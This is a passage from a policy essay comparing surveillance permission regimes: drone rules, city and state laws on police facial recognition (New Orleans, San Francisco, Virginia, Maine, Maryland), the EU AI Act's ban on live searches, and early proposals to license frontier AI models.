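The FAA made its main changes after deciding many individual cases. From those cases, its staff could see that most applicants wanted to take photographs, and later that most wanted to fly at night. When the agency stopped deciding each case, it usually required something else instead, such as passing a knowledge test, fitting a light or broadcasting the drone's identity. The FAA supervised poorly, but outside auditors published two critical reports within three years, which let Congress and the public see the problems.

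Florida's legislators had no such record. They knew police wanted to use drones at crime scenes and over crowds, because police groups supported the bill. They did not know whether the warrant requirement had stopped useful flights, how many warrants officers had sought, or whether officers had abused the exception for urgent cases. A reasonable legislator might still have voted for the crash-scene exception on common sense alone. The crowd exception needed better evidence, since it permitted what the original law was meant to prevent.

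The two processes can't fairly be expected to look the same, because the FAA can count collisions and near misses, but nobody can easily count the people who stay away from a protest because a drone is overhead. How much surveillance a community should accept is a political question, and elected legislators voting in public are the right people to decide it. Their votes in 2021, 2025 and 2026 were unanimous or nearly so. Still, a log of flights would have shown them what they were voting on, and the Florida bill that would have required reports had been introduced six years before they approved drones over crowds.

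The two permissions also affect each other. The US Supreme Court held in 1986 and 1989 that police did not conduct a search when they looked at private property with the naked eye from aircraft at 1,000 and 400 feet. By 2021 it had apparently not decided a case about drones, so the Constitution may offer little protection against a police camera overhead. In practice, flight safety rules have provided some protection. Until 2021, a department flying under Part 107 needed a waiver to fly over people, and it still needs one to follow someone out of the pilot's sight. The FAA wrote those limits to prevent accidents, and it is now removing them for reasons unrelated to privacy. If Part 108 takes effect as proposed, police in states without a drone law will no longer need approval for each long-distance program, and those in Florida and Illinois will be limited only by their state's list of exceptions.

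## 2019 to 2026: city laws on facial recognition

City councils passed most of the early American laws on police facial recognition. San Francisco banned the technology in 2019, and eleven other cities and one state had followed by early 2021. New Orleans, the best-documented case, banned it in 2020, then in 2022 let police use it for a list of violent crimes. The city's first report on the new rules listed 13 searches and no arrests. From 2023, officers also received live alerts from a private camera network. These alerts contributed to dozens of arrests that no city report covered.

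### From a photograph to a wrongful arrest

A police face search usually starts with a still image, such as a frame from a shop's camera. Software compares the face with a database, often of mugshots, and returns the most similar photographs. An examiner then compares eyes, ears, hairline and scars, and a colleague may check the result. The New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, an undated draft policy, treats a match as a lead that cannot justify an arrest by itself. If the offender is not in the database, the best match is an innocent person who looks like the offender. A witness may well pick that person's photograph from a line-up, because the software selected it for its resemblance to the offender. The draft therefore forbids arrests based only on a match and a line-up.

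In 2022 the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, got a warrant for Randal Reid, a Georgia man, over a theft of luxury handbags after facial recognition software identified him. Reid had never been to Louisiana and spent nearly a week in jail, according to Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025). Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a false match and never asked about his alibi. Both men are Black, and tests by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology found more false matches for African American and Asian faces. New Orleans police responded to this point in 2022 by citing the institute's newer results for the most accurate systems, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022).

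### Two kinds of city law

Some cities forbid their departments to use facial recognition, with exceptions. Others allow a department to use a surveillance technology only after the council has approved it and a written policy on how staff may use it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a model for this second kind of law in 2016. The council's approval is a standing permission. For example, the elected councillors vote on a system of number-plate readers and its rules, but not on each search.

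The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, published an early assessment, *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021). It counted 13 bans on facial recognition and 15 laws on surveillance technology in general. Some cities had both.

San Francisco passed a facial recognition ban and an approval process for other surveillance technology in one ordinance. It was the first city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). For other surveillance technology, the police had to explain why they needed it and write a use policy. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, then voted on it after hearing from the public.

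From the start, San Francisco's ban did not cover federally regulated parts of the airport and port, and it left businesses and residents free to use the technology. Police could still use footage from private cameras. Later in 2019 the Board of Supervisors had to amend the ban because its definition of the technology covered not only police databases but also devices such as employees' phones, many of which have face recognition built in. The Board reworded it to cover face recognition on city-issued software, products and devices.

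The approval rules had an emergency exception, which the San Francisco Administrative Code limits to "imminent danger of death or serious physical injury". Officers had to report each use under the exception to the Board. The San Francisco Police Department lists at least six such reports from 2020 to 2023, five on drones and one on the unrest of May 2020.

### San Francisco reverses the default

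In March 2024 San Francisco voters approved Proposition E by 54% to 46%, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E, Limit Police Department Administrative Task Time*. Police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before sending the Board a policy for it. Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco* reported that a member of the mayor's staff had described this to the Board as a "one-year pilot period to experiment". A pilot normally needs approval to continue, but police may keep using the technology after the year unless the Board passes an ordinance disapproving the policy.

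For five years, San Francisco had required its police to seek approval first, as Friedman recommends. Proposition E dropped that requirement for the police, but other departments still need a vote first. In February 2026, for example, the Board approved a policy on number-plate readers at the airport.

Proposition E also exempted police cameras and drones entirely from the approval law. Mission Local (2024) warned that they could then include facial recognition, which the city otherwise bans, and the same interpretation appears in the official summary for voters. The code itself is less clear. The ban is in the chapter from which police cameras and drones are now exempt, but it begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter", so a court could read it as overriding the exemption.

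### Getting the match from someone else

A ban on a city's own use does not settle whether its police may accept results from others. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans in early 2021. In six of the cities, officials thought their police could still get results from other agencies or from businesses. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that another government body runs. Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest, saying, "This does not stop facial recognition."

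Officials also read similar laws differently. In Easthampton, Massachusetts, a police spokesman said officers could use matches from other agencies but not from businesses. In nearby Northampton, the police chief thought both were allowed. An ACLU lawyer replied that Northampton's ban allowed neither, because it forbids the city from spending any resources on facial recognition, including an officer's time.

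In 2020, San Francisco police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun and asked for help identifying him. A regional intelligence center, run jointly by federal, state and local agencies, ran a facial recognition search and sent back a name. The center's director said that the city's ban did not apply to the center and that it ran such a search on every identification request. City officials objected. The police said that several officers had already recognized the man, and that in future they would not use identifications made by facial recognition software.

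The Supreme Court ended a similar workaround for wiretaps in *Benanti* by throwing out the evidence, but only four of the 13 bans in DeGroff and Cahn's table exclude evidence that police obtained in breach of the ban. Seven have an exception for information from third parties. Four let residents sue, and DeGroff and Cahn wrote that litigation under the bans was still to come. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police may struggle to establish whether a tip came from a face search.

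In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, adopted the broadest city ban on facial recognition. It covers restaurants, shops and other places open to the public as well as city departments, with an exception for uses that other laws require. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the ban, and Oregon's bankers asked unsuccessfully to keep using the technology to give police evidence of robberies.

### What council approval produced

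The approval laws made more information public than the bans did. Oakland, California, sends each proposal to a privacy commission that meets monthly. According to DeGroff and Cahn, the commission rejected reports that lacked detail and questioned whether police had broken the law in their emergency use of drones. The council approved a drone policy in December 2020 after the commission debated it at three meetings. The council limited police to drones with the capabilities the policy allowed and barred them from buying drones with city money. At the same meeting, it banned police use of biometric surveillance, which includes facial recognition.

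In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the 2020 report was 62 pages long and covered more than 40 technologies, 26 of which the police used. Councillors then asked for figures on a system of microphones that detects gunshots, including how many shots the microphones had missed but residents had reported.

The same assessment found that many cities did not make their reports easy to find and that others filed vague or boilerplate ones. DeGroff and Cahn concluded that it was too early to tell whether public disclosure reduced surveillance or only documented it. Ten of the cities with approval laws let residents sue over a violation, but usually only after giving the city notice and time to fix it.

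### New Orleans: a ban, then a list of crimes

For years New Orleans officials denied that their police used facial recognition. In November 2020 a local news site, The Lens, reported that officers had been using it through the FBI and the state police. Emails obtained by the ACLU of Louisiana (2020) showed detectives sending photographs to a state intelligence center, with a standard request form, as early as 2018. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known about this and that the department had no policy on it.

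The council voted six to one for a ban that December. The first draft also included an approval process and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system, but The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reported that the council dropped both. The final text forbade officials to use the technology or information derived from it, except for evidence from face searches that the city had not run, requested or known about.

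After New Orleans banned facial recognition, violent crime rose and the police force shrank to its smallest size in decades. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and a coalition of local businesses pressed the city council to lift the ban. Jason Williams, who had sponsored the ban as a councilman but was now district attorney, told his former colleagues that the technology could be "an amazing tool". In July 2022 the council reversed itself by four votes to two.

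The new ordinance listed the violent crimes for which police could use facial recognition, 39 of them by the count in Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). Police could also use it to search for missing people. They had no software of their own, so they sent photographs to the state center. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, an investigator first had to exhaust other ways of identifying the suspect, then get a supervisor's permission to send a photograph. Several of the center's staff had to agree on a match before reporting it. The ordinance prohibited using the technology to track people in public.

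Two weeks later, three councillors who had opposed the change proposed a second ordinance that would have required a judge or magistrate to approve each request. Criminal court judges objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked. According to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), the council then removed that requirement and passed the rest unanimously. At the meeting, resident Jenny Fischman asked why the council had allowed a technology that its judges did not understand. With the requirement removed, approval remained with a police supervisor, who works for the same department as the applicant.

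The second ordinance added quarterly reports to the council on each request, the suspect and whether an arrest followed. It also barred searches in investigations of abortion or consensual sex between adults.

### The reported searches

The reports produced the kind of evidence that Florida's drone law never has. From October 2022 to July 2023, police made 15 requests, 14 to identify Black men and one to identify a Black woman. Verite News, a local outlet, reviewed the results in *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023).

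- Police cancelled one request after identifying the suspect another way.
- They refused one, an identity fraud case, because fraud was not on the list.
- Eight of the 13 searches found no match.
- Two of the five matches were bad, and a third was of a man who had not been in the area at the time of the killing. Police arrested someone else.
- The other two cases were still open.

A federal audit covering 2023 found 19 requests, one of which led to a match that helped investigators. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because answers came slowly and matches were rare.

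One refusal in 15 is a far higher rate than for wiretaps, but the sample is too small to mean much. The refusal shows that the list had some force. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, defended the rules on similar grounds in Audacy's *Is NOPD's use of facial recognition software a bust*. He said the council had meant the technology as a last resort, and that requiring corroborating evidence had prevented false arrests in the city. The homicide case supports him, since police would have arrested the wrong man if they had relied on the match.

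### The private cameras

The reports covered only requests that officers sent through the official procedure. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded in 2009 by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, runs about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and businesses. In 2022 it added live facial recognition, which now works on about 200 of the cameras, mostly in and around the French Quarter. When the system matched a face to its watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025.

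| | Request to the state center | Project NOLA alert |
|---|---|---|
| Faces searched | One still image from a particular case | Everyone who passed a camera |
| Whom it looked for | A suspect in a listed violent crime, or a missing person | About 250 people on Project NOLA's lists |
| Who decided | A police supervisor | Lagarde and his staff |
| Record for the council | Quarterly report | None |
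| Known results | One useful match from 19 requests in 2023 | Dozens of arrests from 2023 to 2025 |

Lagarde's staff took many names from police press releases and social media alerts, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025). He added others himself because they seemed to be involved in serious crime. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, told the ACLU that some were associates of suspected gang members and that Lagarde's staff had found them on social media.

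Lagarde argues that the community controls the system because the people who host his cameras can unplug them at any time. He says he asks police for a case number with each request and plans to publish how many requests he gets. But passersby have no such control, and most of those on Bourbon Street seemed unaware of the cameras when NPR visited, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that surveillance by a private group will bypass the constitutional rules that bind police.

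The alerts were less clearly illegal than the Post's report suggested. The ordinance allowed police to use matches that outsiders volunteered. Lagarde said that officers could not add or remove names, and that the superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had assured him the alerts were lawful. But officers who install an app to receive alerts have in effect asked for all of them, and scanning a street for wanted people is hard to distinguish from the tracking that the ordinance forbade. Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after a captain raised doubts and while the Post was seeking records. She said they would not resume until police were "clearly within the law".

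### After the pause

The cooperation continued despite the pause. Lagarde said that he still sent matches to state and federal agencies and "unsolicited" tips to city police. Emails that Wollenweber obtained show that in November 2025 officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of people they wanted to find. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, written for the ACLU, Stanley (2026) reports that one officer asked for pre-robbery video of a suspect already in custody. On November 5, Lagarde emailed a detective that he had "reactivated" her account.

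The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint against the officers, saying that sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. This resembles the Justice Department's narrow reading of "divulge" in the wiretapping ban of 1934. In both cases, the agency that had to enforce the rule also interpreted it. People arrested after an alert could not challenge this in court either because, according to Stanley, nobody told them about the software.

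The New Orleans council has not settled the matter. Two members proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have authorized live facial recognition through Project NOLA, with rules and reporting duties. After several postponements, one of them, Oliver Thomas, withdrew it in August. His mayoral campaign told Axios that the ordinance needed more study, and mentioned a new state law on immigration enforcement (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Kirkpatrick would prefer the city to run its own live system, and said of Project NOLA that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise."

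The police department's draft policy would let officers use facial recognition to locate people as well as identify them. A lieutenant would have to approve each search, and the person would have to be missing, wanted on a warrant, a suspect in a listed crime or about to cause serious harm. The policy would also require a log of every request, including requests to "any outside entity", so the reports would have included the emails to Lagarde.

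New Orleans has become more cautious about related technology. In August 2026 the council voted unanimously for quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* that in September the city refused money from a $300 million federal program for high-tech policing.

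### Do the bans cost solved crimes?

When San Francisco passed its ban, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that facial recognition would help police find suspects and missing people faster and more cheaply. Kirkpatrick made the same argument from experience in 2025. The Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value* reports that after ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail that May, Project NOLA's cameras identified two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the alert, and police soon caught both.

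The New Orleans results differ for the two kinds of search. Searches of still images solved almost no crimes in the first 15 months after the ban on them was lifted, so that part of the ban had probably done little to hinder investigations. Bad photographs explain some of this. The first search under the new rules failed because of a "low quality photo", according to a summary of Politico's reporting by the NCJA, a criminal justice association. A department with better images or a quicker service might solve more crimes.

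Live alerts led to dozens of arrests, and stopping them has probably prevented others. Nobody has published how many of those people police would have caught anyway, or how many alerts identified the wrong person. In the only comparable American trial with public results, police in Tampa, Florida, used live facial recognition on the street in 2001. They logged many errors and did not identify a single person from the police database. The software has improved a great deal since then.

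### Does permission grow?

Civil liberties groups expected the 2022 permission to expand, and by 2025 the council was considering live scanning of everyone in the French Quarter. Agaro concludes that police who could not follow modest limits should be put back under a ban. This is Hartzog's argument about habits and equipment. New Orleans had both, since officers got used to the alerts before any councillor had voted on them.

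The list of crimes did not grow between 2022 and 2025, and the one attempt to authorize live scanning failed. Councils and voters loosened only San Francisco's approval rule and New Orleans's ban. The ban did not prevent a rise in crime in New Orleans, and the city's officers had secretly used face searches before any law covered them. Unauthorized use grew through a supplier that the ordinance did not bind. A tighter rule on outside sources, with a log and a penalty, would address that use more directly than a shorter list of crimes.

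A tighter city ordinance would still bind only the city. The ACLU of Louisiana argues that if New Orleans built its own live system, state and federal agencies could access it with a warrant and ignore the city's limits on its use. Sarah Whittington, the group's advocacy director, told NPR that "nothing in a city ordinance could protect people" if those governments stepped in. This fear has helped stall Kirkpatrick's plan for a public system, so for now Lagarde's is the only live network in the city.

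## 2020 to 2026: state and European laws that list permitted uses of facial recognition

In 2021, Virginia forbade its local police to use facial recognition. It permitted the technology for 14 purposes in 2022 and let that permission expire in 2026. While the permission lasted, police chiefs had to publish annual reports on their use of the technology. No department reported any searches, although three later admitted that they had used it.

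By the start of 2025, 15 states had a law on police use of facial recognition, according to a list in the Royal Examiner, a local news site. The European Union's AI Act went further in one respect by requiring a court or an independent authority to approve each live search of a public place.

### Virginia's default ban

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies* (2021) barred local and campus police from buying or deploying the technology unless a statute expressly authorized it, so police could not rely on their general powers. Any such statute would have to require police to keep the system under their exclusive control and its data confidential, and anyone else would need a warrant to obtain the data.

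No authorizing statute existed when Virginia's law took effect in July 2021, so in practice the law was a ban. It did not apply to the Virginia State Police, who could compare a photograph with a database of mugshots.

This is close to the default that Friedman recommends, and as he predicts, people who wanted police to have the technology took their case to the legislature. The Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported that lawmakers voted to lift the ban eight months after it took effect. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) linked reversals like Virginia's to a surge in crime and lobbying by developers. Clearview AI, which sells searches of faces collected largely from social media, hired six lobbyists who helped drive the change in Virginia, according to Virginia Mercury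 reporting cited in Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*.

Delegate Marcia Price argued against the Virginia bill by recalling Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for shoplifting. She said that when he denied the theft, the officer told him, "Well, the computer said you did." Majorities of both parties in both chambers still voted for the bill, as did every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) cites these votes in the bill's favour.

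### The list of 2022

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) let police use the technology to help identify crime victims, witnesses, missing people, the dead, and people who are detained or cannot identify themselves. It also allowed police to use it in cases involving identity fraud, imminent threats to public safety, or trafficking in people, weapons, drugs or wildlife, and to vet undercover officers.

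The first entry on Virginia's list allowed police to run a search to help identify anyone they reasonably suspected of "a crime", and it set no minimum for how serious the crime had to be. This made much of the rest of the list unnecessary. The entry would have covered both the fraud search that New Orleans police turned down and the shoplifting case that Price described.

The act also dropped the terms that the 2021 law had set for any authorization, including exclusive control and the warrant requirement. A department could now upload a suspect's photograph to a company's database. Because one legislature cannot bind the next, lawmakers were free to remove conditions written in advance.

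Nobody outside the department had to approve a search. Instead, the state's purchasing division checked the software, and could approve only algorithms that had scored at least 98% "true positives" on a relevant dataset in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Results also had to vary only minimally by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, though the act did not define "minimal". In effect this was approval regulation, which tests the product and not its use. A true-positive score measures how often the software finds someone whose photograph is in the database, not how often it suggests an innocent person as a match when the offender's photograph is missing.

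Other conditions applied to each department and each search:

- Police could not cite a match as grounds for a warrant, but a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence.
- They could not track an identified person through public places in real time, or build a database of faces from live video.
- A department had to publish its policy before its first search, and tell the local governing body 30 days before buying a system.
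- It had to keep a history of every query. By April 1 each year the police chief had to publish the number of queries, the leads and closed cases that resulted, the types of offence, and demographic information about the people searched for.
- An operator who ran a search for an unlisted purpose committed a misdemeanour. A second violation was a more serious misdemeanour and cost the operator the job.

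The criminal penalty was stricter than anything in the city laws. But the act did not exclude evidence from unlawful searches or give the subject of a search a right to sue.

### The empty reports

Local police could begin using facial recognition once the State Police had published a model policy, which was due by January 2023. The act required a state agency to study the resulting data and recommend improvements by November 2025, eight months before the act was due to expire. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) had no data to study, because no department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024 and the State Police had reported none from 2022 to 2024. Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) again reports zero queries and states that the force stopped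 using its software in March 2024.

The department then sent a questionnaire to 199 local and campus police departments and got 154 usable answers. Three said they had used facial recognition in those two years. No other department was known to have used it, and none of the three appeared in the public record. Two had not reported their use because the cases were still open, and the third had not known it had to report.

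The first two may have acted legally, because the act let a chief leave out anything that "may compromise sensitive criminal justice information", a term that covered both open investigations and police techniques. Publishing the number of searches would rarely compromise a case, but the act did not explicitly require chiefs to include it regardless.

The questionnaire also asked the other departments why they had not considered the technology, and let them give several reasons.

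| Reason | Times given |
|---|---|
| No money for it | 67 |
| Never thought about it | 57 |
| Not enough staff | 37 |
| Not useful for the department's usual cases | 22 |
| Hard to comply with the reporting guide or model policy | 8 |
| Other | 11 |

Few departments blamed the rules, although one chief called the law "a moving target" and would not spend money on facial recognition. Another department wrote that it had access "through partner agencies if the need should arise". The questionnaire counted a search by another agency as use, so this department had not yet needed that workaround.

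These answers weaken the argument that the 2021 ban left many crimes in Virginia unsolved. Most departments did not use the technology when they were allowed to, mainly for reasons unrelated to the ban. The ban may have mattered more to a few large forces. Police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach, for example, had both tried Clearview AI before it. The survey went only to police departments, so it does not cover sheriffs' offices.

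### Bristol, and the expiry

Bristol, Virginia, a city of under 20,000 people on the Tennessee border, began using Clearview AI in June 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*, only the lieutenant in charge of investigations can normally run a search, with a deputy chief as backup. Chief Byron Ashbrook told the site that officers should treat a match "like an anonymous tip". The department's policy bars searches from phones, calls for random audits twice a year, and lists 18 permitted uses, compared with the state's 14. It also puts the lieutenant in charge of approving requests, running the system and auditing it, so he is largely checking his own work.

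Bristol's searches in 2025 should have appeared in a report due on April 1, 2026. The act expired three months later. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a guide for police and prosecutors, lists the act among laws ending that year and shows no replacement in its contents. The campus police section of the Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, reverted to its 2021 wording on July 1. The section on local police had the same expiry clause and should also have reverted. Bristol would then have had legal authority to use facial recognition for only 13 months.

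The 2022 act's expiry appears to have left the State Police, the force with the widest reach in the state, without statutory limits on facial recognition. The 2021 ban had never covered them. Their limits came from a section that the 2022 act added to the Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, which listed permitted uses, banned live tracking and required reporting. That section lapsed with the rest of the act, on the same day local police lost their permission to use the technology.

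Virginia's legislators planned better than most by setting an expiry date and ordering a study in time to inform the next vote. Florida did less when it regulated drones. Virginia's plan failed because the study relied on departments' own reports, which contained nothing.

### Who decides in other states

Maine and Maryland wrote narrower lists of permitted uses than Virginia did. The table compares the Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021) and the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024) with Virginia's expired act.

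| | Virginia, 2022 to 2026 | Maine, since 2021 | Maryland, since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles a search | The police department | The state motor vehicle bureau, or the State Police for searches outside Maine | The police agency; a trained person must verify each result |
| Crimes | Any, on reasonable suspicion | Serious crimes, on probable cause; most carry a year or more in prison | A list, including violent crime, child abuse, trafficking, stalking and hate crimes |
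| Photographs searched | Any, including a company's | Government databases | Driving licences and mugshots; others by agreement |
| What a match can prove | Nothing towards a warrant; may help show innocence | Not enough alone for an arrest or search | Can support a warrant alongside independent evidence; not admissible at trial |
| After a breach | Misdemeanour; dismissal for a second | Evidence excluded and data deleted; lawsuits for court orders; discipline | Evidence excluded, with exceptions; lawsuits to compel compliance |

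Maine's law is the strictest of the three about workarounds. It forbids every public body in the state to use a system, request a search, hold the results, or make an agreement with anyone else to do any of these, with exceptions for specific requests. In an emergency that threatens life, an officer can go straight to the FBI or another state's agency and report the request to the State Police afterwards. But a separate clause lets officials use "evidence that has been generated from a search" if it relates to a specific crime, and police could argue that this covers a match volunteered by a private network such as Project NOLA.

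Maine's motor vehicle bureau also has a more limited role than a judge. Officers must have probable cause, but the statute does not require the bureau to check whether they have it.

Maryland's list of crimes is longer and more specific, but its eleventh entry covers any crime whose circumstances pose "a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security". Police decide which crimes qualify, as they decide which cases are urgent under Florida's drone law. Maryland's law still settles several problems that arose in New Orleans. Police may not search live video. Prosecutors must tell defendants which systems and databases police searched, and nobody may tell a witness before a line-up that software picked the suspect. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) repeats that results are only leads until officers investigate further.

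Maryland's law requires a person who has completed the state's training to verify each result before police use it, but it gave the state until June 30, 2026, to create that training, 21 months after the rest of the law took effect. On a literal reading, no agency could properly use a match until the training existed.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Acts of 2020 Chapter 253* (2020) requires police to send a written request for a facial recognition search to the registrar of motor vehicles, the State Police or the FBI. Except in an emergency, they need a court order. Review by a judge is a more independent check than Maine's, but the order requires only "specific and articulable facts", a lower standard than Maine's probable cause. State Police who investigate fraud in identity documents are exempt from the written-request rule.

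The ACLU of Massachusetts says police there secretly used face searches for years and largely failed to tell defendants about them. A judge's order does little for a defendant who never learns about the search. In October 2025, a committee of the Massachusetts Legislature recommended *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), which would replace the current section of the law.

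Under Washington's law, passed in 2020, police may identify people live or track them over time only with a warrant, in an emergency, or under a court order about a missing or dead person. They can search a still image without a judge's approval, though a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause. An agency must publish an accountability report and hold public meetings before it starts using facial recognition. Judges who rule on warrants for live use must report each year which ones they granted and denied, much as Title III requires for wiretaps.

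### Europe: a ban that each country can relax

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. It forbids police to use live facial recognition in publicly accessible places except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
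- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking or organized robbery, if the country's maximum sentence for the offence is at least four years.

Police who want to use the cameras at a railway station to find an abducted girl have to go through these steps.

1. Their country must already have passed a law that allows live searches for this purpose. Each country may permit all three purposes, some of them or none, and without such a law a judge cannot approve the search.
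2. The police assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
3. They send a reasoned request to a court, or to an independent authority whose decision binds them. It must find, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and the search must have limits on time, place and people.
4. The cameras compare passing faces with the girl's. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.
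5. They notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products. No decision that harms someone legally may rest only on the system's output.

In an urgent case, the police may start at once but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the request is denied, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, including the results. Title III allows 48 hours for an emergency wiretap.

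The two authorities that receive the notices report to the European Commission each year, and the Commission publishes totals. Its template for the national reports must cover the number of authorization requests decided and the results, so refusals should be visible, whereas the text of the American wiretap reports no longer shows them. The published totals leave out operational details, so readers could not use them to check on any one police force.

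Article 5 also bans the use of AI to build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is relevant to Bristol's supplier. Nobody can authorize an exception to this ban, although a judge can approve live searches under the same article. Hartzog's proposal to ban some practices outright and Friedman's preference for authorization can evidently coexist in one law.

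The main gap in the EU AI Act's ban is that it covers only live searches. If police search recorded footage later, the Act's looser rules for high-risk systems apply. The definition of "live" includes short delays, to stop police from evading the ban by waiting a few minutes. Breaking Article 5 can bring a fine of up to 35 million euros, but each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU rules on policing, so the limits on live police searches do not bind them in the same way.

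Hungary was an early test of the EU's rules. In March 2025 its parliament banned events that break its law restricting how children may see homosexuality portrayed, and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. The ban was aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, far less serious than the crimes on the EU's list. Civil liberties groups argued that the new law broke Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on whether sending camera images to a state institute for comparison counts as live facial recognition, which a government can influence by how quickly the institute replies. A huge crowd marched that June, and police said afterwards that they would not penalize those who took part.

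Police in the German state of Hesse began using live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025, under a state law that allows its use in cases involving missing people, victims and terrorist threats. EU countries that adopt such laws must notify the European Commission within 30 days.

### Which records can be checked

The laws differ most in who records the searches. In Virginia, each department reported its own searches, and answers to a questionnaire disproved a published count of zero. Maryland also has each agency report on and audit itself every year. Its audits are more useful than Virginia's reports because the public defender can demand to see them, and a defence lawyer has a reason to look for errors.

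In Maine, the offices that receive facial recognition requests and run the searches keep the log, so it includes officers who forget to report or do not know they have to. The log gives the date, the officer's name, the databases, the offence, and the race and sex of the person under investigation. It is a public record, but the law does not require anyone to publish it, so people have to request it.

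Massachusetts combines both methods. Police report their searches to the state every quarter, and the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security compiles them in its *Facial Recognition Searches Annual Report*. The courts and the offices that run the searches also have records of the requests, so an auditor could compare the sets of records. This makes the Massachusetts law the easiest of the American laws to check, at least for searches made through official channels.

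Logs don't record searches that officers run outside the logged system. If a detective in Maine tried a commercial app, the motor vehicle bureau would have no record of it, just as New Orleans's quarterly reports did not mention the emails to Lagarde. Virginia's questionnaire revealed use that the official reports had missed, at very little cost to the state. It worked because it went to every department, including those that had reported nothing, and covered searches by other agencies and by companies.

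## 2023 to 2026: proposals to ban or license frontier AI

Under laws on police facial recognition, permission covers a search for a stated purpose. Most proposals to license frontier AI would instead license a model or the company that builds it, so one decision would cover every later use of the model.

Suppose a company trains a new general-purpose model. A hospital wants to use it to sort emergency patients, a bank to assess loan applications, and a chemist to plan experiments. If the law licensed models, a regulator would decide once, before release, whether to allow the model. If the law licensed developers, the regulator might not review this model at all, because the company would already hold a licence. The hospital, the bank and the chemist would each need permission only if the law licensed uses.

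### Licences for models

The idea of licensing frontier AI became prominent on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for a law. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for licensing frontier models, reports that the framework would require developers to manage risks, test before deployment, control their data and report incidents to get a licence, and would let regulators audit applicants.

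The senators' framework covered general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. Including high-risk purposes brought it closer to licensing uses, but developers would still have held the licences. Congress never enacted the framework.

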